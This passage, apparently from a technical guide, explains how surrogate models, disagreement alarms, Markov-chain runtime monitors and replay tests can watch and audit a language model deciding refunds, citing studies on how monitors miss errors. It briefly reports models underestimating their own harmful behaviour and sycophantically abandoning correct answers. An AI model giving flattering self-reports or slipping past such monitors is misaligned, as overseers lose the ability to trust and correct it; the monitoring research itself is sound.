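These requests were easier to sort than the Quora questions, because many were plainly safe or plainly harmful. If a model refused all the plainly harmful ones, 57% of the "likely harmful" ones and almost nothing else, always predicting compliance would be correct about 74% of the time. On requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others, prediction accuracy fell to between 56% and 79%.

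Forecasts made with high confidence were more accurate for only some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence on 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of those. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at its highest confidence, which was below its overall accuracy. A shop that wants to act on a model's confident forecasts has to check how accurate they are first.

### What a surrogate has to beat

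A model could forecast its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything particular about itself. For example, most models refuse to explain how to build a bomb, so a model could forecast its own refusal from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. Gondil didn't compare the forecasts with another model's, but *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) did so for twelve models and nine tests of behaviour.

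Each test has many conditions. In the test of sycophancy, for example, a condition is an academic subject, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user pushed back. They then tried to predict these rates in several ways and computed the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
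|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, given its measured record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's statement about "capable AI agents in general", given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' statements about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

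The best prediction was made without consulting the model. In the sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, so its answers could not help identify the subjects where it gives in most. Models' estimates of how often they would behave harmfully were also 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour helps it predict that behaviour a little, but also changes the behaviour it is learning to predict. There is also no good evidence that a model learns more from such a record than another model would. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change an answer. After training on the same data, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

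The average of 0.53 covers very different tasks. Other models' behaviour predicted which subjects a model would find hard with a correlation of 0.83, but on one test of agents that have to follow a policy the correlation was −0.09. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of the measurable variation that is specific to one model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation with other models' behaviour and $c$ is the noise ceiling. This share was about 4% for hard subjects and up to 97% for the policy tests. Where it is small, a surrogate fitted to one model's decisions has little to add to what everyone's models do.

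The shop can make the same comparison by having three other language models decide a few thousand of its requests. The tree is a useful guide to this particular model only if it matches the model's decisions more often than the majority decision of the other three does, both overall and in each region. If the other models also refer most legal threats, their decisions predict the shop's model much better on those requests than the tree does.

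Blandfort and Pawar had a language model write new scenarios similar to the real test cases, then measured the target's behaviour on them. This was a poor predictor of the target's behaviour in the actual tests, with a correlation of 0.14.

### Predicting some decisions from others

A model's assessment of a case predicts its decisions much better than its account of its own habits does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked each model 16 questions about each case. One domain had 500 patients who might need a test for kidney disease. The others were the game Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability ("how likely is it that this player is the werewolf?") and others for a decision, sometimes with stated costs or betting odds.

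They then summarised each case by a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. The probability that the model says yes to decision $j$ is

$$\text{logit}\,P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

with $\beta_j$ above zero, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Suppose $z$ is the refund model's belief that a customer's claim is genuine, and the fit gives $\alpha = -1.7$ and $\beta = 2$ for approval. The model is then equally likely to approve or refer when $z$ is 0.70. It approves 94% of the time when $z$ is 0.9 and 29% of the time when $z$ is 0.6.

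To test this, the researchers estimated $z$ from some of the answers to a new case and predicted the rest. The concordance (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for small ones. For the best models, one stated probability provided more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together. The equation also worked, though less well, for domains and ways of posing the decision that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Weaker models were less consistent, and often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was posed as a bet.

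This fits with the results on self-prediction, because nobody asked these models to describe themselves. However, the shop must call the model at least once for each request to get $z$, so the method can't replace the model on a year of old requests. After one call, it could predict how the model would decide the same request under a stricter rule or a higher cost of error. The prediction works best within one run, because when a model reasoned in writing first, about half of the variation in its stated probabilities for a case came from the particular reasoning it had produced.

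### An alarm for disagreements

To monitor the live model, the shop runs the tree alongside it and sends every disagreement to a member of staff. The alarm then fires on 300 of 10,000 requests. Suppose that 20 of the model's 10,000 decisions are harmful errors, and 15 of these are among the 300:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Other decisions | 285 | 9,695 | 9,980 |
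| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The alarm catches 75% of the errors, and 5% of its alarms are correct, so staff read an average of 20 flagged requests to find one error. They would find an average of 15 errors in 300 flagged requests, compared with 0.6 in a random sample of the same size, which makes the search 25 times as productive.

The shop can improve on this by using the direction of the disagreement. If the harmful errors are all refunds that the shop should not have paid, staff can ignore requests that the model refers and the tree approves, since a person will see those anyway. In the earlier test set, the model approved only 110 requests that the tree referred. If these include all 15 errors, nearly one alarm in seven would be right. Ignoring the other disagreements also removes the alarms for the 80 legal threats, which the tree wrongly approves.

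With 1% noise in the model's single live answers, the alarm would fire about 400 times instead of 300. The shop could run the model four more times on each flagged request and take the majority answer. If that answer matches the tree's prediction, the customer received an unusual decision by chance, which may be worth correcting.

In practice, the shop doesn't know about the five errors the alarm missed. Suppose staff check a random 300 of the 9,700 decisions that didn't trigger the alarm and find no errors. By the 3/n rule, the error rate among those 9,700 could still be 1%, or 97 errors. The alarm might then have caught only 15 of 112 errors, or 13%. Even if the shop found all 20 errors, catching 15 of them would be compatible with a true catch rate between about 51% and 91%.

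Many papers on monitors report AUROC, which summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a live alarm uses only one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that reads the internal activations of language-model agents. It had an AUROC of 0.922, yet at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of 38 positive cases. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19 to 20% on the test data. The counts in the shop's table take more work to collect, but they measure how the alarm performs at the threshold staff will use.

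### Errors that the surrogate has copied

The alarm misses any error that the tree also makes, and the shop trained the tree to copy the model's decisions, including its errors. Suppose the model accepts any attached image as proof of purchase, even a photo of the product, and the order system records every such image as a receipt. The tree learns from the model's decisions to approve these requests too, so the alarm never goes off for them.

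Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic for two models that check each other. If they make errors at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of cases on which both are wrong is

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

and disagreement exposes a share

$$C = 1 - \frac{FA}{\min(p_1,p_2)}$$

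of the more accurate model's errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors coincide on 0.5% of cases, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. If the weaker model repeats every one of those errors, they coincide on 5% of cases and disagreement exposes none.

In the refund example, the model is wrong on 20 requests. The tree is wrong on 290, if we count only the 285 false alarms and the 5 errors it shares with the model. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.6 requests on average. The correlation is only 0.06, but comparing the model with the tree still misses a quarter of the model's errors. Small correlations matter this much because errors are rare.

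Higher fidelity can therefore make the alarm better or worse. If the shop adds the legal-threat question to its tree, the alarm fires 240 times instead of 300 and still catches all 15 errors, as long as none of them involve threats. If the shop instead adds a question that reproduces the 15 errors, the alarm catches none of them. A perfect surrogate would never disagree with the model, so the alarm would never fire. Because both questions raise the fidelity score, the shop can't use the score to tell whether the alarm has improved, and needs to test the alarm on a set of known errors.

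One remedy is to use a checker that was not trained on the target's decisions. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) runs the first model's answer through a second language model and measures how improbable each word is under the second model. This method needs no reference answers and can flag errors that the first model makes with full confidence. However, separately trained models also share errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same claims, and for some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false. Choosing models from different developers barely helped. In one comparison, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

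Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that 61 is more than 72, each has given one wrong answer. The shop could ask its model, in separate calls, whether a request meets the refund criteria and whether it fails them. The check misses consistent mistakes, such as accepting the photo as a receipt. It also can't find the tree's errors, because the tree can't contradict itself. To find those errors, the shop still needs people to review a random sample of the decisions that raised no alarm.

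### Agents that act in many steps

So far the model has made one decision per request. An agent takes a series of actions, and a monitor that waits for a harmful one may be too late. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, which appeared at the software engineering conference ASE in October 2026, use a surrogate that predicts where a series of actions is heading. It is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. ProbGuard builds and uses it as follows:

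1. An expert defines the unsafe situation and the yes-or-no facts that describe it, which are the predicates. For a household robot these might be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "it has been away for more than ten minutes".
2. The system records runs of the agent and reduces each moment to the answers to these questions. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state. Three predicates give at most eight.
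3. It counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps it took from the state in which it was in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of 16.8%.
4. It smooths the counts, so that a move nobody has seen yet doesn't get a probability of zero.
5. From the smoothed probabilities, it calculates the chance that the agent will never reach the unsafe state from where it is now.
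6. During a live run, it steps in when this chance falls below a threshold.

The smoothed probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is

$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

where $n_{ij}$ counts the observed moves from $i$ to $j$, $n_i$ counts all moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves from $i$ that are possible at all.

Suppose the shop replaces its refund model with an agent that can ask the customer questions and issue the payment itself. It must check the receipt before paying. Three states are enough: *open* (no check and no payment yet), *checked*, and *paid unchecked*, which is unsafe. A run ends for the monitor's purposes when it leaves the open state. In 1,000 recorded runs, the agent takes 2,500 steps from the open state:

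| Next state | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1,500 | 0.60 |
| Checked | 950 | 0.38 |
| Paid unchecked | 50 | 0.02 |

With this many steps, smoothing changes almost nothing. Let $q$ be the probability of staying safe from the open state. The agent either checks the receipt on its next step, or stays in the open state and faces the same chances again, so

$$q = 0.38 + 0.60\,q, \qquad q = \frac{0.38}{1-0.60} = 0.95$$

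With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor never intervenes, although the agent breaks the rule in 50 of 1,000 runs. This chain doesn't distinguish between open requests, so the monitor can only intervene in all of them or none.

Now suppose that ten of the runs involve a legal threat, and the agent pays without checking in six of them. A predicate for legal threats splits the open state in two. From the new state, the agent stays in it 15 times, checks the receipt 4 times and pays unchecked 6 times. Smoothing turns these counts into 16, 5 and 7, and the probability of staying safe is 5/(5 + 7), or 42%. The monitor would now intervene at the start of every such run but not in the others, where the probability is about 96%. As with the refund tree, the surrogate averages a small region in with the rest unless it has an input that marks that region.

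Smoothing matters more in a region this small. If the agent had checked the receipt in all ten runs, the raw counts would give a 100% chance of staying safe. The smoothed counts would give 11/12, or 92%, which allows for mistakes that might not appear in ten runs.

### Warnings, false alarms and unfinished tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on driving and on household tasks. No language model controlled the vehicles. Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic, drove them in a simulator. The test therefore shows that the method doesn't depend on the kind of agent, but it is no evidence about language models. Each of seven scenarios ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule, and the researchers measured how long before this the monitor gave its warning. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms:

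| Threshold | Shortest warning | Median warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

ProbGuard warned of every violation in advance, but at a threshold of 0.7 it also flagged every safe drive, so the 38-second warning means little. At 0.3, the only threshold without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, which is hardly enough time to brake.

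In the household tests, GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot. The monitor either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue:

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
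| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule removes 94% of the unsafe outcomes, but also more than four fifths of the completed tasks. Much of the safety gain comes from halting more tasks. The unsafe and completed rates add up to 100% without a monitor and 13% under this rule. If no task counts as both, halting 87% of tasks at random would have left about 5% unsafe and 8% completed, which is not far from the actual result.

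Warning the robot works much better than halting it. Halting tasks at random until only 14% were unsafe would have left about 21% completed, less than half of the 48% completed with the warning. After a warning, the robot can turn off the stove and carry on with the task instead of abandoning it.

The chains were built from only 30 recorded runs per scenario or task. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 185 runs in the driving tests and 530 in the household ones to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ten percentage points of the truth. Some household tasks would need about 100,000 runs.

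### Whether agents behave like Markov chains

A Markov chain assumes that the next move depends only on the current state. But a refund agent that has already asked for the receipt twice may give up and pay. The *open* state doesn't record how often the agent has asked, so more data would not help the chain account for this.

*TraceToChain*, the method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), tests this assumption before anyone relies on the chain. It groups an agent's steps into states automatically, fits a chain that ends in success or failure, and applies two checks. One compares the predicted distribution of the number of steps to success with the observed one. The other asks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the predictions enough to justify the extra parameters:

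$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the chains with one and two steps of memory, which measure how well each chain fits the data, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of parameters. A negative value means that the longer memory improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters, so the method rejects the one-step chain.

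The memory check was essential in a test on 15 artificial data sets in which the next step depended on the previous two states. The timing check passed all 15, while the memory check rejected them all. A chain can therefore predict how long an agent takes and still misrepresent how it moves between states. When a chain fails, the fix is usually a better set of states, such as one that includes a predicate for "has asked for the receipt twice".

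Once a chain passes, it can answer questions that the recorded runs don't answer directly. The probability of reaching success within $d$ steps is

$$R(d) = (1 - Q^d)\,\frac{S}{1-Q}$$

for a chain with one unfinished state, where $Q$ is the probability of staying in it and $S$ that of moving to success. For the refund agent, $Q$ is 0.60 and $S$ is 0.38, so the chance that it has checked the receipt within three steps is $(1 - 0.216) \times 0.95$, or 74%.

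*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also fitted chains to half of the runs for each of seven agent designs and tested them on the other half. All of these runs were generated by a Markov chain with some noise added. The predicted success curves stayed within 5.3 percentage points of the observed ones, which shows that the method can recover a chain where there is one. It is still unknown whether real agents' runs fit a chain, and ProbGuard's chains have not been tested this way. The shop can apply the memory check to its own agent's logs.

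### Why not run the target model itself?

For a single request, the shop should usually run the model itself, because the model's answer is exact apart from noise, while the tree's is a guess. Karvonen and colleagues likewise point out that anyone with access to a model can run it to see the effect of an edited prompt. In one of their cases, this showed the effect of parameter names more convincingly than any surrogate would have. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

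Someone had to think of renaming the parameters, though, because running a model only gives results for the tests people think to run. A readable surrogate helps people decide what to test. The shop can see from the first line of the tree that the model's decisions change at around 30 days, and can then confirm this with a few requests on either side.

Running the model is also impossible or pointless in some cases. The supplier may have withdrawn the version that made last year's decisions. Running an agent to find out whether it will make a payment can mean letting it make that payment. For monitoring, a second run of the same model is a poor check on the first, because it repeats every error that isn't due to chance.

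Cost is a weaker reason to use a surrogate than it used to be. Running the model five times on each of 10,000 requests takes 50,000 short calls, which many companies can afford. Cost matters more at millions of requests, or when the shop wants to test dozens of possible rule changes.

### Why not replace the model with the readable one?

If a small tree can perform the model's task, the shop may not need the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use a readable model from the start for decisions such as bail or medical treatment. She argues that a surrogate can't match its target everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the target. A surrogate that agrees with its target 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. If something goes wrong, people have two models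 to troubleshoot.

A surrogate can also match a system's decisions while relying on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and claimed that COMPAS relied on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations".

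She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of these inputs, about 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake.

Rudin says this argument is strongest where the data consist of meaningful columns, and a refund request contains both columns like these and a letter. Using the shop's tree to make the decisions would be a bad idea, since in the alarm example it makes 290 errors and the model makes 20. Rudin instead proposes fitting a readable model to the correct decisions, without using the language model. Eshbaugh's results support her, because some surrogates did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. But the shop would first need a set of correct decisions, and the close calls from Yao and colleagues show that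 written rules don't always provide them.

A reasonable compromise is to use the language model only to identify whether the letter contains a receipt, a date or a legal threat, and to let a readable decision tree make the decision from those facts. Basu and Chakraborty found that this made most, but not all, of the models they tested more consistent. When it works, the tree is the actual decision rule rather than an approximation of one, so the shop only has to check that the model identified the facts correctly.

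Replacement is also not an option for a regulator, customer or outside auditor who wants to know how a company's model decides but has no say in which model the company uses. For them, a surrogate with known weak regions is better than the company's description of its own policy.

A company that wants to switch can do so gradually. With TRACER's deferral, described in the previous section, the surrogate replaces the language model for only some requests. *Poodle* (2025) describes a system that replaces a language model with a small surrogate for one task, after running both side by side in a trial. The system can keep sending a fraction of requests to both afterwards, and return to the language model if the surrogate gets worse. A shorter trial saves more money but is more likely to miss a bad surrogate. At the shop, a trial of 1,000 requests would include only about ten legal threats, so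 staff should check those separately before switching.

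## Detecting that a new model version decides differently

Anthropic released five versions of its Claude Opus model between February and September 2026 (Guo, *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, 2026). A shop that rents such a model to decide refunds may get different decisions from a new version, even with the same prompt and rules. Behavioural drift is a change in the target model's decisions on the same inputs between versions or dates. Before concluding that its model has drifted, the shop has to check that the difference doesn't come from a change in the requests or from the model's ordinary randomness.

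### New requests or a new model

Suppose the model referred 30% of requests last month and 26% this month. It may have become more lenient, or customers may have sent a different mix of requests. The model refers 95% of late requests and about 14% of the others. If late requests fell from 20% of traffic to 15%, the referral rate would drop to 26% even if the model decided requests the same way as before.

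The tree never changes, so any change in its referral rate must come from the requests. On the new mix, the tree would refer 25.6% of requests, down from 30%, and the shop could conclude that traffic explains the drop. But this only works for attributes that the tree uses. If legal threats doubled from 1% to 2% of traffic, the tree's agreement with the model would fall from 97.0% to 96.2%, which would look like a change in the model even though the model was the same.

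To fix this, the shop replays a saved set of requests through both the old and new versions and compares the decisions one by one. Any differences can't come from a change in traffic, because both versions received the same requests.

Everything else has to stay fixed too, including the retrieved past cases, the settings and the code that turns the model's text into a decision. In one test in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from the same model output raised measured accuracy on maths problems from 23% to 57%.

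A replay can be cheap. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) ran frozen sets of public test inputs on four years of model releases for a few dollars per model or less. In one test, an instruction to a coding agent contradicted the project's documentation. Some agents always followed the instruction without mentioning the conflict, and others never did so. The same model could also behave differently when other software ran it, so the shop should replay requests through the software that handles its live ones.

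The shop can't rely on the supplier to announce every change. In spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names and recorded the code OpenAI attaches to each answer to identify the system that produced it (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026). Even the names with a fixed date each returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code doesn't prove that any decision changed, since it may reflect only new hardware or software.

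*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports more direct evidence of an unannounced change. When asked, Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the end of its training knowledge, but on six days in September it gave August. On those days its comments were 16% longer and it scored hypothetical reforms lower, while its scores for presidents' actions hardly changed. Users were probably getting a different model or configuration under the same name. The shop should therefore replay its set on a schedule as well as after each announced update. It should also run the set several times while the old version is still available, because afterwards it will have only the saved answers.

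### Why the old tree can seem to improve

Suppose the new version decides as the old one did, except that it refers 10 of the 100 requests with a legal threat instead of 80. The tree approves all 100, so it used to match the model on 20 of them and now matches it on 90. Its overall agreement with the model rises from 97.0% to 97.7%, and the disagreement alarm from the previous section goes off 230 times instead of 300. Staff may well see both changes as improvements, although 70 requests that used to go to a person now end in an automatic refund.

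With only two possible decisions, every changed decision either turns an agreement with the tree into a disagreement or does the reverse. If $w$ decisions changed where the tree used to be wrong about the model, and $r$ changed where it used to be right, then

$$F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}} = \frac{w - r}{n}$$

In the example, $w$ is 70 and $r$ is 0. If another 70 decisions had changed on requests where the tree used to be right, fidelity would have stayed at 97.0% even though 140 decisions had changed.

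The two fidelities still limit how much can have changed. On the same inputs, the share of changed decisions satisfies

$$|F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}| \;\leq\; \frac{w+r}{n} \;\leq\; (1-F_{\text{old}}) + (1-F_{\text{new}})$$

which puts it between 0.7% and 5.3% for the shop. A large fall in fidelity on fixed inputs is therefore good evidence of a change, but a steady or rising fidelity is poor evidence that nothing changed.

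A better tree, one that referred every legal threat, would have revealed the change, because its fidelity would have fallen from 97.6% to 96.9% with the new model version. A surrogate loses fidelity only when the model changes in a region where the surrogate used to be right, and it is most often wrong in small regions.

Fitting a second tree to the new version's decisions probably wouldn't reveal the change either. With the same limits on size, both trees would have the same four leaves and no question about legal threats.

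### Counting flips in pairs

The direct method doesn't need the tree. The shop runs each version once on every saved request and counts the flips in each direction. Let $b$ be the number of requests that went from referral to approval, and $c$ the number that went the other way. If the model hasn't changed, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so $b$ behaves like the number of heads in $b+c$ coin tosses. It has a mean of $(b+c)/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$. The distance of $b$ from its mean, in standard deviations, is

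$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This is McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. When nothing has changed, $z$ is above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty.

Suppose the noise floor is 2% and noise flips split evenly between the two directions. In 10,000 requests, noise then produces about 100 flips each way, and the legal threats add 70 in one direction:

| Replayed requests | Refer to approve | Approve to refer | $z$ |
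|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 170 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 at random | 17 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 with a legal threat | 71 | 1 | 8.2 |

The change is unmistakable with 10,000 requests. In a random sample of 1,000, the seven real changes are hard to tell from the 20 noise flips. The shop would need about 4,300 random requests for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If it replays only legal threats, ten requests would give it a chance of about 85%, and 100 are more than enough.

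Pairing the two versions' decisions on the same requests also makes the test much more sensitive. If the shop took a separate sample of 10,000 requests for each version and compared the referral rates, 30.0% and 29.3%, $z$ would be only about 1.1. The shop would need roughly 15 times as many requests to be as sure as with pairs, because the two samples would also differ by chance in how many late or expensive requests they contain.

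The two answers in a pair must also come from the same procedure, so the shop should compare single runs with single runs, or majorities with majorities. Suppose the new version behaves exactly like the old one, and 1% of single runs go against the majority answer. If the shop compares the old version's majority answers with single runs of the new one, 70 of the 7,000 requests with a majority for approval will appear to have moved to referral, but only 30 of the other 3,000 to approval. That gives a $z$ of −4 even though the model hasn't changed.

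Real noise floors are often above 2%. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two language-model judges with fixed versions compared pairs of answers to 80 prompts, ten times each. Their flip rates ranged from 2.9% to 7.6%, depending on the judge and the order of the answers. With a noise floor of 6%, the shop's 10,000 requests would give about 370 flips one way and 300 the other, and $z$ would fall to 2.7.

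### Two versions of an AI reviewer

In November 2026, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that had not yet announced its decisions. Each model rated a paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as acceptance. On papers drawn at random, the newer versions were far stricter:

| Versions compared | Papers | Older version accepts | Newer version accepts | Accept to reject | Reject to accept |
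|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

Variation between runs is too small to explain drops of 52 and 53 points. When Guo reran the same version on a smaller set of 22 to 24 papers, the decision changed on one paper for each Opus version, five for Gemini Flash and three for Hydrogen. Gemini's decisions changed in both directions.

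The prompt can't explain the drops either. When Guo told both Opus versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions, the gap between them on the smaller set was 79 points. A change to the surrounding software can also affect one version and not the other. Replacing the system prompt, the standing instruction that the review software adds, left all of Opus 5.5's ratings unchanged but cut Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57%.

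Guo didn't fit a surrogate, but we can work out from the counts how well a perfect surrogate of Opus 4.6 would have predicted Opus 5.5. It would have accepted 113 of the 183 papers and rejected 70. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 of those 113 and all of the other 70, so the surrogate's fidelity to the new version would have been 48%. A surrogate that rejected everything would have scored 90%. Tracking fidelity would have worked well here, because the model changed its decision on more than half of the papers that the surrogate used to get right.

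Resetting the cutoff could partly repair a surrogate that predicts a score. Guo also asked each model for a paper's percentile rank among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although the two versions' acceptance rates differed by 44 points. When Guo counted the top 30% of each version's percentiles as accepted, the versions agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 under their original ratings. A surrogate that had learned the older version's ranking would therefore still give a fair idea of which papers the newer version ranks higher.

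Resetting the cutoff would only partly fix the problem, however, because the order of the papers had also changed. Of the 17 papers in each version's top 30%, only about 12 were in both. The change was larger than noise would explain, since percentiles from two runs of the same Opus version had a correlation of 0.87 or 0.94.

The new cutoff also has to come from the new version's decisions. Opus 4.6 accepted papers above its own 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions had cutoffs between their own 52nd and 58th percentiles. The two Gemini versions had almost the same cutoff, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the newer one placed papers lower, with a median of 56.5 compared with 75 for the older one.

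The versions also differed in what they criticised. Guo removed the scores from both versions' reviews of the same papers and had both versions rate each review without seeing the paper. Replacing the older version's critique with the newer version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Opus 4.6 questioned a paper's novelty in 18% of its reviews, and later Claude models did so in 46 to 83%. A concept-based surrogate of Opus 4.6 might therefore have had too few examples to learn how much a lack of novelty counts.

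The size of the drift depended on the papers. The gap between the same two Opus versions was 68 points on one set of new submissions, 44 on another, and 14 on a set of 21 papers from the previous year.

### Newer versions are not always stricter

Of the eleven generation-to-generation updates in Guo's study, six lowered the acceptance rate by 25 to 71 points and five changed it by 12 points or less. An update can also make a model more lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same 348 research proposals, and Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on 48 test cases, half of which the researchers had chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, but on ordinary proposals the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The shop's vignettes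 could exaggerate a change in the same way.

Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote a different, specific justification for each proposal but gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A surrogate that always predicted that score would have 93% fidelity.

Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change, and these responses can be adapted to surrogates. If only the scale of the scores has changed, adjusting the surrogate's cutoff is enough. If the order of the cases has changed, the surrogate needs refitting, because a new cutoff can't restore the order. If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, as Mistral did, its scores aren't worth imitating. In their tests, about 200 calls on a fixed set of cases were enough to tell these changes apart. Most updates involve some reordering. Even for Qwen, where the main change was in the scale, 37% of the proposals in the top 30%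 changed with the update.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction, so it misses changes that cancel out. Such changes are common when someone compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them, so that it needs less memory or computation. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with the originals on seven tasks. Accuracy changed by at most about two percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

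Dutta and colleagues explain why nearly as many answers improve as get worse. A model's first choice usually has a smaller lead over its second when the first choice is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. For a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B on a multiple-choice test, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Enough of the changed wrong answers became correct to offset most of the losses.

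Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, taken from public test results. The median share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the median change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracies, the two models got different items right.

Two compressed versions of the same model can differ even more. Singh compressed a Qwen model in two ways and tested both versions on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies were 0.6 points apart, but only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second on 8.5%. McNemar's test gives a $z$ of about 0.4 for these figures, although exactly one version was right on more than one problem in six.

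The shop should therefore also compare the total number of flips with the noise floor. Two runs of the old version produce about 200 flips in 10,000 requests, while an old run and a new run produce about 270. If the counts come from separate runs, this difference has a $z$ of about 3.2, which is less than McNemar's 4.3. But it would still be about 3.2 if 35 of the changed decisions had gone each way, while McNemar's $z$ would be zero.

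Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two versions are equivalent, as the 1,000 random requests demonstrate. To show equivalence, Singh recommends declaring a margin $m$ in advance and testing whether the net difference is reliably smaller than that. If two versions with no true net difference disagree on a share $p_d$ of cases, an 80% chance of passing the test takes about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.49\,\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

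cases. A margin of two percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, typically requires 2,164 questions. GPQA, which is harder, requires only 749, because compression changes fewer answers there. With its 2% noise floor, the shop would need about 1,240 requests for a margin of one point.

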